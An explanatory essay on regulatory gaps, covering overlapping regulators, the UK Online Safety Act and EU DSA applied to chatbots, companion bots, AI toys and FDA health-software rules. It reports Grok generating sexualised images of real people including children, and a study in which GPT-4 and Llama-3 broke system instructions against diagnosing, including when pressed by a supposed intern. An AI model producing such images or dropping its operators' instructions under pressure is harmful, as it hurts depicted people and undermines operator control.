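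Regulators can also compare what a firm tells them with what it tells its customers. Tesla told California that its software was driver assistance but sold it to the public as Full Self-Driving, much as BetIndex held a betting licence while advertising a "football stockmarket". Such a mismatch is easy to spot and a good reason to look more closely, though it does not show which description is right. The FDA can already make this comparison, because its test for intended use counts advertisements as evidence of what a product is for. Under California's testing rules, Tesla's advertising did not change the software's level of automation.

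## Do these cases show that the gap caused the harm?

Football Index, London Capital and Finance (LCF) and Wirecard all operated under partial or confused supervision, and people lost a lot of money in each case, but this doesn't show that the gap in supervision caused the losses. Football Index might have collapsed even under a single attentive regulator, and many other products may have done no harm even though it was unclear who regulated them.

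### Inquiries follow disasters

Most of the evidence about gaps between regulators comes from cases that ended badly, because governments rarely order inquiries into products that worked. Because of this selection, the inquiries alone can't show whether products in a gap fail more often than others. Suppose ten of the 1,000 products on a market fail, and inquiries find that five of the ten had fallen into a gap. If 100 of the 1,000 products were in a gap, 5 per cent of those failed, compared with about 0.6 per cent of the rest, which would make gaps look dangerous. But if 500 were in a gap, the failure rate was 1 per cent in both groups, and there would be no sign that gaps did any harm.

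*Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) compares five disasters, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2010 explosion that killed 29 people in New Zealand's Pike River coal mine. Black chose clear examples that independent bodies had already investigated at length. She defines a regulatory disaster as one that the design or operation of regulation at least partly caused. This suits her purpose of learning how regulation breaks down, but it means every case in her sample has a regulatory cause by definition.

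In his review of Football Index, Sheehan mentions two other firms that both the FCA and the Gambling Commission were regulating in 2021. The firms already had financial authorisation when the Commission opened in 2007, and then sought licences for fixed-odds betting. The FCA told Sheehan that dual regulation of these firms did not appear to have caused problems.

Binary options, the all-or-nothing contracts that the FCA now bans for ordinary consumers, were also once regulated as gambling in Britain. The Gambling Commission licensed British sellers, but firms from elsewhere in Europe could sell to British customers without its licence. The Commission thought the contracts needed financial regulation. The Treasury began consulting in March 2015, and legislation moved the contracts to the FCA in January 2018. The process was slow, but regulators and ministers did settle who should regulate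 them. Sheehan spends about two pages of his report, which runs to more than 180, on the episode because his subject was BetIndex.

A fairer test would start when products launch. Researchers could list every product that one regulator referred to another and follow all of them for several years, whatever happened. They could begin with the referrals that the FCA and the Commission make under their 2021 memorandum.

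Black traces the Deepwater Horizon spill partly to the conflicting jobs of the Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties from offshore drilling and also policed its safety. Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* tests whether such combinations generally do badly by comparing 144 federal agencies, using performance scores for 1,062 government programmes. According to a Cato Institute review, regulators with several purposes scored 32 per cent lower on average than other regulators, and 17 per cent lower than agencies that did not regulate. But Carrigan also argues that combining competing missions can still be better than separating them. An agency with several missions may score lower because its job is harder, and splitting it creates a new boundary for officials to coordinate across.

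Hindsight also distorts how people judge policy after a crisis. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, uses the example of the levees that failed in Hurricane Katrina. A bipartisan inquiry later concluded that their designers had planned for "standard" storms rather than the worst ones. That choice looks like an obvious mistake after a severe storm, but building for the worst case everywhere would be very expensive. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*, Coglianese and Carrigan (2012) argue in *Oversight in Hindsight* that critics and lawmakers typically blame regulation first after a disaster, and that reform is not always necessary or wise.

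### What the Football Index review could establish

Ministers asked Sheehan whether different regulatory action could have kept the product off the market in that form, or prevented the collapse and the losses. He called any answer speculative. The immediate causes he listed were the suspension of football during the pandemic, BetIndex's response to it, and how customers then behaved. BetIndex might have survived if it had grown more slowly or spent less on advertising and dividends, but to judge that, he would have needed the company's records and help from forensic accountants.

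He was more confident that clearer warnings would have kept some customers away or reduced their stakes. As he understood its powers, the Commission could have used licence conditions to control BetIndex's language, whatever the FCA decided about the trading. His firmest claim about cause therefore concerns a power that one regulator already had, so it is weak evidence that the gap between the two caused the losses.

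The gap probably did cause delay, though. Sheehan found that over a long period the Commission spent much of its work on BetIndex on the unresolved question of responsibility, while the company kept accepting customers. In January 2020 alone it signed up 20,000, equal to about 7 per cent of the accounts it had when it failed. A ban on new customers at the start of that month would have protected these people, but it might have brought forward existing customers' losses.

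FCA authorisation might also have reduced customers' losses through the national compensation scheme, but Sheehan took no view on whether their claims would have succeeded.

### Missing powers, money and will

A regulator can do little about a product it has no legal power over, but one with full power may still lack the staff, understanding or will to act. At Pike River, the officials who issued mining licences had no mandate to consider health and safety, so nobody examined safety at that stage. Adding safety to their mandate would have had a limited effect, because the government had cut the inspectorate's funding and the country had only two mining inspectors.

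Political pressure can hold back a regulator even when it has broad powers. The British government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 for £46 billion. The inquiry cited by Black found that the Financial Services Authority had felt constrained from challenging the bank's business model because politicians wanted London to remain an international financial centre. In the United States, the Minerals Management Service tried more than once to tighten its safety rules before Deepwater Horizon, but industry, Congress and the White House budget office blocked it.

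Coglianese adds that it is unrealistic to cut agencies' budgets and still expect them to find every risk among hundreds of thousands of businesses.

The cases in earlier sections also differ in how much the missing remit mattered:

| Case | Did a regulator have power to act? | What else got in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Football Index | The Commission could set licence conditions or suspend the licence, but the FCA's power over trading was in dispute | The Commission feared a run, and the FCA had other priorities |
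| LCF | The FCA could consider the firm's unregulated bonds | Staff set warnings aside |
| Wirecard | BaFin could ask for an examination of the accounts, but did not supervise the parent company as a bank | Officials misjudged the warnings, and the company was deceiving them |
| Titan | The Coast Guard could treat paying customers as passengers | Nobody put together what several offices and agencies knew |
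| E-cigarettes | After *Sottera*, the FDA had to write a rule before it could use its tobacco powers | The rule took years, and the early evidence of harm was weak |

E-cigarettes are the clearest example of a missing power, since the FDA tried to regulate them and a court stopped it. Even so, teenage use peaked after the agency had issued a rule covering them. A clearer remit would probably have helped LCF's bondholders and Titan's passengers least, because the agencies concerned already had the necessary powers. With Football Index and Wirecard, doubt about who was responsible gave hesitant officials one more reason to wait, and it's hard to know what they would have done without it.

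### Can a gap be useful?

A new product may not suit any existing set of rules. If a regulator forces it into the nearest category too early, customers may lose something useful, as American investors perhaps did with index participations. Leaving the product alone gives people a chance to find out what it is good for. It also spares the seller from satisfying two agencies that want much the same information, a burden that is heavier for small companies.

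Some laws usually still apply to the product in the meantime. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that existing laws already address most of AI's harms because they apply whatever technology a company uses. American agencies can act against deception, discrimination and unsafe products whether or not an algorithm was involved. ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024) sorts 28 concerns about AI by the policy response each needs, separating those that call for AI-specific regulation from those that general regulation can address.

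New rules can also fail. Ho's *AI Regulation* examines four popular proposals for governing AI in the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It warns that lawyers may propose technically impossible rules and computer scientists may propose infeasible or illegal solutions.

The main reply is that a few gaps may do far more harm than all the others do good. Kolt (2024) argues that overlooking rare catastrophes is harmful, and that market forces are unlikely to prevent them in AI because developers do not bear the cost of harm spread across society. To take an invented example, if 99 of 100 unregulated products each brought £1 million of benefit and the other caused £200 million of harm, society would lose £101 million overall. A researcher who picked 20 of these products at random would have an 80 per cent chance of seeing only successes, so a small sample of ordinary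 products can easily hide the danger of gaps, although studying only disasters can exaggerate it.

Experimenting is also much easier to justify when someone is watching the results and can stop the trial. The FCA knows that deposit aggregators are largely outside its perimeter and has said what might justify bringing them in. With Football Index, the Commission did not properly examine resale until 2019, so it learned very little from the first three years of trading.

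### Attempts to count the gaps

Counting gaps directly, without waiting for disasters, would avoid some of these problems. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a researcher in AI governance, did this for the United States and summarised the results in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?* He searched four academic databases, found 5,240 candidate articles, and kept 241 published between 1976 and February 2018. From these he identified 50 existing or future "regulatory gaps", cases where technology had advanced beyond the law's ability to govern some behaviour. He sorted them into four categories, adapting a framework by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses.

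| Category | Gaps | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 6 (12%) | AI creates a problem that needs a response of its own | Clinical trials cannot easily test diagnostic software that keeps learning |
| Obsolescence | 10 (20%) | AI makes a rule irrelevant or unenforceable | California's insurance discount for safe drivers could go to people whose cars drive themselves |
| Targeting | 13 (26%) | A rule covers AI that it should leave out, or misses AI that it should cover | Colorado's drink-driving law might apply to someone whose car is driving itself |
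| Uncertainty | 21 (42%) | It is unclear how to classify the technology | Scholars and the US defence department disagree about which weapons are autonomous |

Gutierrez concluded that existing American policy was fairly well suited to AI and that adapting it would usually be enough. The FDA's problem with software that keeps learning offers some support, because Congress later let the agency approve planned changes in advance. But the 12 per cent figure does not mean that the other 44 gaps had been closed, because an obsolete rule stays obsolete until someone amends it. The largest category, uncertainty, is the closest to remit ambiguity, although it also includes disputes over definitions that don't involve two regulators.

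The review shows what kinds of problems scholars had noticed by early 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. It can't be used to estimate how much harm those problems caused, because it counts each gap once, whether the gap affects a few drivers or every hospital patient, and because some of the gaps were only predictions.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares what federal documents discuss with what experts worry about. The paper uses 684 proposed and enacted documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model had classified which of 14 sectors and 24 risks each document covered, and in how much detail. In a separate survey, 272 experts had rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5.

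To compare the experts' ratings with the documents, Hung and colleagues converted each rating *v* to a scale from 0 to 1, using (*v* − 1)/4. They then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, about 20 per cent of the documents on fraud and manipulation mention finance, so if the experts' rating for finance is 5, the difference is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. They combined the 24 differences for each sector into a single score, giving extra weight to large ones. Finance had the biggest mismatch. When they also accounted for how much detail the documents gave, finance and health care had the two biggest mismatches.

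This does not mean that finance and health care are the least regulated sectors, because the database mostly leaves out general laws that do not mention AI, and both sectors have many. For example, a law against discrimination in lending can apply to a bank's software without using the word "algorithm". The score also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and most differences are positive simply because few documents mention every sector. The score can therefore be used to rank sectors for further investigation, but not to measure the size of a gap.

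Hung and colleagues also note that cybersecurity documents may call for departments to coordinate without making any of them responsible for the work. That is closer to remit ambiguity than a low count of documents is. Only nine of the 684 documents mention risks from AI systems interacting with one another, although the experts thought several sectors were highly vulnerable to these risks.

None of this shows how long a gap lasts. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the lag between a new AI capability and the regulatory response one of the most consequential unknowns in the field. Hung and colleagues found that some federal measures took up to 664 days to go from proposal to enactment, but that figure excludes the time before anyone proposed them.

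Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found 101 laws, bills, strategies and guidance documents that dealt with general-purpose AI. Twenty-five of these governed a single sector, such as finance or elections, and contained 97 of the 382 relevant provisions. The sample included the EU, Britain, Japan and Brazil but excluded the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

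Governing AI through one sector can be quick, because the regulator already has power over the firms. But the rules cover only those firms, and often only the events that the regulator already monitored. South Korea has a general AI law, but the country's only provision on reporting serious AI incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. A reporting duty under data protection or money-laundering law may not cover a serious AI failure that involves no data breach or suspicious payment.

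Schwab and colleagues also recorded missing rules, which most databases do not. They recorded a jurisdiction as having no rule on a subject only after completing a predefined search, and they asked outside experts to check the results. Readers can therefore tell a jurisdiction without a rule from one that nobody had checked. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no duty of their own to report serious incidents.

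The researchers also identified 144 bodies with some role in governing AI, 113 of which existed before they took on that role. About half of the 144 had enforcement powers. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, only four had such powers, and one of those existed only in a bill.

The absence of a rule from this dataset does not prove that a harmful product would go unsupervised. The study left out defence and most general law and covered only four subjects: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. It also recorded what documents require, which can differ from what people do. The sample contained no binding Japanese law on general-purpose AI, but an expert in Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

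## Which rules reach a general chatbot?

A general chatbot can look up train times, draw a picture, comfort someone after a break-up and remember the conversation a week later. Most of the rules that might apply to it were written for search engines, social networks and physical goods. They cover some of its functions but not others, so two replies that look the same on screen can differ in legal status.

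### What Britain's Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act requires online companies to assess and reduce the risk that people will come across illegal content on their services, or that children will come across harmful content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it. The Act became law in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, but Rei-Anderson (2026) points out in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that it mostly reflects older concerns about how content spreads.

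According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Online Safety Act covers user-to-user services, which let people share content with each other, and search services, which let people search more than one website or database. It also covers services that publish pornography, which must check their users' ages. A chatbot is covered if it fits one of these descriptions or is part of a service that does, like the chatbot in Meta's Messenger app.

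The Act does not apply to a chatbot that neither searches the live internet nor lets users share content with each other, and that cannot produce pornography. Its developer therefore has no duty under the Act to assess whether it might encourage a user's suicide, although a search engine's provider must assess the risk of leading people to material that encourages suicide.

Adding web search brings a chatbot under the Act, but not necessarily everything it produces. Ofcom (2026) said in a February statement that pictures and videos a chatbot creates without searching are generally out of scope. The exceptions are pornography and anything users can share with other users of the chatbot.

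It is also unclear whether the Act covers the text a chatbot produces. The Act's search duties apply to content that people may encounter in results presented "in response to a search request made by the user". If a chatbot runs a search that the user did not request, Rei-Anderson thinks even the pages it finds might not qualify. Some services let users design characters for other people to chat with. In 2024 Ofcom suggested that whatever these characters write is user-generated content and therefore regulated. Rei-Anderson doubts this, because the Act's definition requires that another user may encounter the content, and a private chat has only one user.

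### The Grok images

In early January 2026 there were widespread reports that people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok had an account on Musk's social network, X, and was also available as a separate service. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

Suppose one man asks the Grok account on X to undress a colleague in a photograph, and another makes the same request in the separate Grok app. Other users can see the picture on X, so X has to assess the risk of such images, try to prevent people from encountering them and remove them quickly. Only the man who asked for it can see the picture in the app, and Grok made it without searching the web, so these duties do not apply. If he posts it on X, X has the same duties as it would for a picture drawn by a person.

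This is why Ofcom could investigate X but could not investigate the Grok service that runs separately from X for creating illegal images. The Grok app can search the web, but the search duties don't cover the images it creates. Ofcom also considered investigating xAI under the pornography rules, but those mainly require age checks, which would not stop an adult from making a fake nude image of a colleague.

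Even on X, Ofcom's investigation concerns the spread of the images more than their creation. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, the offence of creating them was not yet in force when Ofcom opened the case. It came into force on 6 February.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the case was still open in October. Ofcom had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. After X fixed it, Ofcom set aside the child protection part of the case without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), from The News International, cites Reuters' finding that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not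 consented. Ofcom clearly had power over X, but nine months into the case it had not issued even a provisional decision.

### Britain's power to extend the Act

With Football Index, the two regulators disagreed privately about which of them was responsible. Ofcom, by contrast, said publicly which chatbots it could not regulate, and that made the problem much easier for ministers to address.

Ministers were not sure at first that there was a problem. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, told Parliament that existing regulation already covered AI sector by sector, but asked lawmakers to point out any gaps (Hersey, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act’s gaps*, 2025). Less than three months later, two other ministers wrote that the Online Safety Act had "an uneven application to generative AI services" (Hanson and Levitt, *Letter from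 Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). They proposed a power to fix this through regulations, which would let the government consult on the details later.

The House of Lords wanted a stronger measure and voted on 18 March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend Ofcom's powers and offered a progress report by the end of the year. Baroness Kidron, who had campaigned on the issue, said that chatbots were already grooming and coercing children and that she had met with "process, not action" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

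The bill became law on 29 April, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. An AI service is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if AI generates only a small part of its content. This definition covers chatbots whether or not they can search the web or share content.

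The power covers a narrower range of harms. Regulations cannot change the Online Safety Act's definition of harm, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* notes that the measures are limited to illegal conduct. A chatbot that tells a lonely 13-year-old it understands her better than her friends do probably isn't producing illegal content. Social networks must already protect children from some harmful material that is legal, but section 248 does not give ministers a general power to extend those duties to chatbots.

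On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is consulting on how to close the gap, not whether to, and proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf.

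Companies in scope would have to assess and reduce the risk of producing illegal content. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The gap will therefore last more than a year after the Grok reports.

Rei-Anderson warned in February against simply extending the Act to cover chatbots. The Act's risk assessments cover how easily, quickly and widely content can spread, which makes little sense for a private conversation. Companies might also respond by monitoring what users write, which would reduce their privacy. And a site like Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, could struggle to check each one for illegal output. Section 248 allows exemptions for particular kinds of service, which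 might help Hugging Face. A new category could have duties designed for conversations, but the monitoring problem would remain, because it is hard to know what a chatbot tells people without monitoring its conversations.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Union also had to fit a chatbot into older categories. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, with the strictest duties for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, whereas Britain's search engine category excludes standalone chatbots.

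ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to face the Digital Services Act's duties for very large online search engines. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (2026). It must then assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to elections, children and users' mental well-being. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* adds that OpenAI will need annual independent audits and a compliance team separate from its other operations.

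The European Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it can respond to queries in several ways, including by searching the web. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format.

OpenAI reports 159.1 million search users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only some of ChatGPT's users there, and that most people don't experience it through search. OpenAI counts its search users itself. ChatGPT is so far above the threshold that the counting method hardly matters, but for a smaller chatbot it could decide whether the strictest rules apply.

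It is still unclear whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT does not search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging service. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which they think might include the chat function. According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and chat were one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps.

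Wider coverage would also help outsiders study chatbots. The DSA lets approved researchers request data from designated services to study the risks those services pose. A researcher studying election misinformation would presumably want ChatGPT's ordinary replies as well as its search results.

### Why not call it a platform?

The Commission could have considered designating ChatGPT a very large online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Stan (2026), in *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, argues that OpenAI might have welcomed that designation. Platforms mostly carry material that their users upload, and the law generally shields them from liability for it if they remove illegal material once they know about it. Designating ChatGPT a platform could have implied that its replies were also someone else's material.

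Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells a user that a local shopkeeper has a fraud conviction, and the shopkeeper sues. A social network sued over a post could point to the user who wrote it. No user wrote ChatGPT's reply, but if the Commission had labelled ChatGPT a platform, OpenAI could have argued that it was only a host. A court might well have rejected that argument, because the label would not determine who produced the words.

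The platform label would also have fit ChatGPT poorly. The Commission classed Reddit and Roblox as platforms because they let users spread third-party content to the public, whereas ChatGPT normally replies to one person.

But the search engine label does not settle liability either, because the DSA treats search engines as intermediaries too. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the law professor Joan Barata doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the DSA's three main kinds of intermediary, which transmit, temporarily store or host information.

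### The same election question, asked twice

Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT whether a local candidate supports rent controls. ChatGPT searches the web, summarises three news articles and links to them. A week later, while chatting with ChatGPT about her own rent, she asks the same question. This time it answers from its training data without searching, and confuses the candidate with someone else.

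| What happens | EU: Digital Services Act | Britain: Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT searches and summarises articles | OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to elections | Search duties may apply, but a false claim about a candidate's policy is not normally illegal content |
| The model answers without searching | Unclear, and depends partly on whether chat is a "related system" | The reply is outside the illegal content duties |
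| The voter posts the answer on a large social network | The network must assess and reduce risks to elections | The network has duties if the post is illegal, which it normally is not |

The voter may not notice that ChatGPT searched the first time and not the second. The DSA may not cover the second answer, even though it has no links, which makes it harder for her to check, and it comes in the middle of a conversation about her own problems.

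If only searches count, OpenAI could also reduce its duties by having ChatGPT search less often. That would probably make its answers about current elections worse. Treating chat as a related system would remove this incentive.

Extending the Online Safety Act to standalone chatbots would change little in the British column, because the planned rules concern illegal content and most political falsehoods are legal. There are good reasons to keep them legal, since few people want a regulator deciding which claims about a candidate are true. The DSA avoids some of this difficulty by requiring the company to manage the overall risk to elections.

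### Companion chatbots

Some people use chatbots as friends or romantic partners, either by choosing a product sold for that purpose or by continuing to talk to a general one. In November 2026, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported that about 80 per cent of children and two-thirds of adults in the UK use chatbots, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the same day. The survey figures do not measure harm, and a chatbot may help a lonely person.

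A companion chatbot can cause harm without sending any single message that a regulator could call illegal. For example, a teenager may gradually stop seeing friends over months of affectionate conversation. Online safety law is poorly suited to such cases because it mostly deals with individual pieces of illegal or harmful content. DCMS also points out that the conversations are private and may last for hours, so parents and regulators find it hard to see what is happening.

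Some US states have laws about the relationships that chatbots simulate with users. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation.

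California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for customer service bots and some video game characters. Operators must have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and must remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

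These definitions depend on how the chatbot behaves, so a developer cannot avoid them just by calling its product a productivity tool. California's could cover a general assistant that remembers its users and talks to them warmly. New York's is narrower and may exclude a general chatbot that never brings up feelings unprompted.

The duties are modest. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening may never reach the three-hour reminder, despite spending about 30 hours a month on it. Crisis referrals may help in an emergency, but they do little about growing dependence. California's protections for minors depend on the operator knowing the user's age, which gives companies some reason not to ask users how old they are.

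### AI toys

Putting a chatbot inside a toy adds another set of laws. *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products, And Out of Regulatory Reach* (Steinberg, 2025) describes how different American laws cover different parts of such a toy.

If an eye comes off a talking teddy bear for five-year-olds and a child could choke on it, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act. If the bear records children's voices without their parents' permission, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act under the federal law on children's online privacy. But if the bear tells a child to keep secrets from her parents, neither the product safety rules nor the privacy law covers what it said. The FTC might still intervene if the maker had advertised the bear as safe for young children, because it can punish deceptive or unfair practices, but it has set no standards for how a toy should talk to a child.

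Each agency can therefore do its job and still miss the feature that makes the bear different from older toys. Steinberg cites an FTC settlement with the toymaker Apitor, which concerned data collection, not the psychological effects of AI products. He also describes a 2024 study in which children aged three to six were more likely to trust a friendly robot than a human. If that result holds for toys, a bear's bad advice could matter more than the same words on a screen, but the study does not show that talking toys have harmed anyone.

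The bear may also record a friend who comes to play. According to Steinberg, roughly a dozen states require everyone in a conversation to consent to a recording. The same bear may therefore be legal in one state and break wiretapping law in another.

Regulators can sometimes stretch an older law to cover a toy like this. Germany banned an internet-connected doll called My Friend Cayla as an illegal spying device. That worked because regulators objected to the doll's ability to listen. A rule against hidden microphones would not cover a toy that openly listens and then says something harmful.

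Steinberg wants the FTC to coordinate the agencies and work with the government's standards institute on behavioural standards for children's products. A simple standard might require a maker to test how its bear responds when a child mentions matches, medicines or a secret. These tests could not cover every conversation, just as physical safety tests don't cover every way a child might pull off a toy's eye.

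### How much existing law already covers

The Grok case considerably supports the argument that existing laws, mainly consumer, privacy and criminal law, already deal with much of the harm. In Britain it was already a crime to possess a sexual image of a child, whether or not AI had made it, or to share an intimate image of an adult without consent. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It could examine how xAI developed Grok and whether the company had safeguards against harmful images, questions close to those Ofcom could not investigate. Rei-Anderson pointed to this investigation when urging the government not to rush.

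Parliament also made it an offence to make or supply "nudification" software in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Osborne Clarke notes that the new offences on image generators apply to companies as well as individuals. These laws are easier to apply to a product built for the purpose than to a general chatbot that can also undress people in photographs, because the chatbot's maker can point to many legitimate uses.

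But prosecutors usually act after somebody has committed a crime, while the Online Safety Act requires a company to look for risks beforehand. Privacy law also imposes some duties in advance, but only where a company handles personal data. A photograph of a real woman clearly qualifies, and so do a user's own messages. Privacy law mostly doesn't cover whether a chatbot's affectionate replies are good for the user.

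Existing law therefore covers the Grok images better than it covers companionship. A 14-year-old in Britain might talk to a standalone chatbot every evening and gradually stop seeing her friends. Consumer law may help if the company misled her family, privacy law if it misused her messages, and criminal law if the chatbot encouraged her to kill herself. Otherwise, it is hard to name a British regulator with a duty to look at what the chatbot was telling her.

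## Who regulates AI that gives health or money advice, or acts for a user?

People who diagnose illness or recommend investments for a living usually need a licence, and so do many companies that move other people's money. General chatbots now do some of this work, often in a single conversation. According to *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care*, a chatbot can go within minutes from explaining the terms in a pathology report to estimating the chance that a cancer will return or recommending an operation. The chatbot's declared purpose stays the same throughout, so a rule based on that purpose treats all three replies alike.

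### Health advice from a general product

Suppose a man tells a general chatbot that his chest feels tight and asks whether he can wait until morning. If it replies that he probably has indigestion, it has in effect diagnosed him. But FDA oversight depends on intended use, so a developer has a good argument that it doesn't sell a medical device if it sells a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis. *Emerging shadow health systems* (van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week.

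In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents on health software that it does not regulate as a device or chooses to leave alone. One of them, *General Wellness* (2026), covers low-risk products intended only to support a healthy lifestyle. The agency doesn't plan to check whether such products are devices. Software that tracks sleep and exercise may claim that it can help people live well with anxiety, but the policy does not cover software that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder.

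A wellness product may also suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, provided it does not name a disease. The man's chatbot would break that condition if it mentioned a heart attack. However, a product outside the wellness policy isn't automatically a device, because the FDA would still have to show that it has a medical purpose. The policy's test for low risk was also designed for physical dangers. A product fails the test if it pierces the skin, is implanted or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without specific controls. Bad advice could arguably count under the last criterion, but the guidance gives examples like sunlamps and implants.

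The second document, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains when software that helps a health professional make decisions is exempt from device law. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
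4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software meant to advise patients fails the third condition and counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products. Software that gives advice in an emergency fails the fourth, because a doctor has no time to check the advice. The man with chest pain has no time to check it either, and he lacks a doctor's training, yet his chatbot can fall outside device law because its developer disclaims any medical purpose.

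Even software for doctors may not meet the fourth condition if it uses a language model. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that a model's explanation of its advice is more generated text, not a record of how the model reached its answer. The explanation may also cite a real study that does not support the claim, which a doctor would discover only by reading the study.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revisions as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Under one change, the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software would otherwise be exempt. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger found it unusual for the agency to make changes this large without seeking public comment (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). But the law firm Covington saw no fundamental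 shift towards deregulation in the decision-support guidance, which kept many existing policies (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

### Can instructions keep a model from acting like a device?

A developer might try to stay outside device law by instructing its model not to give specific medical directions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested such instructions on 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation, that it could only support a professional's judgement, and that it must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

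The researchers then gave each model a scenario from each of five medical fields. In each scenario, they asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency, such as cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. They ran every scenario five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each type of request.

Both models followed the instructions on preventive care, although Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52 per cent of Llama-3's were device-like, meaning they named a specific diagnosis or treatment. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change these overall rates. The researchers also tried a plea from a supposed intern who did not know what to do. With the basic instructions, 80 per cent of GPT-4's answers to this plea and 36 per cent of Llama-3's were device-like.

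Breaking the instructions was not always harmful. If a user's friend is struggling to breathe after a bee sting, a chatbot that recommends an adrenaline injector may save the friend's life. The friend may die if the chatbot refuses because it lacks FDA authorisation. Weissman and colleagues judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems generous, because the recommendations they list include aspirin for an opioid overdose and for a severe allergic reaction, and aspirin is not standard treatment for either.

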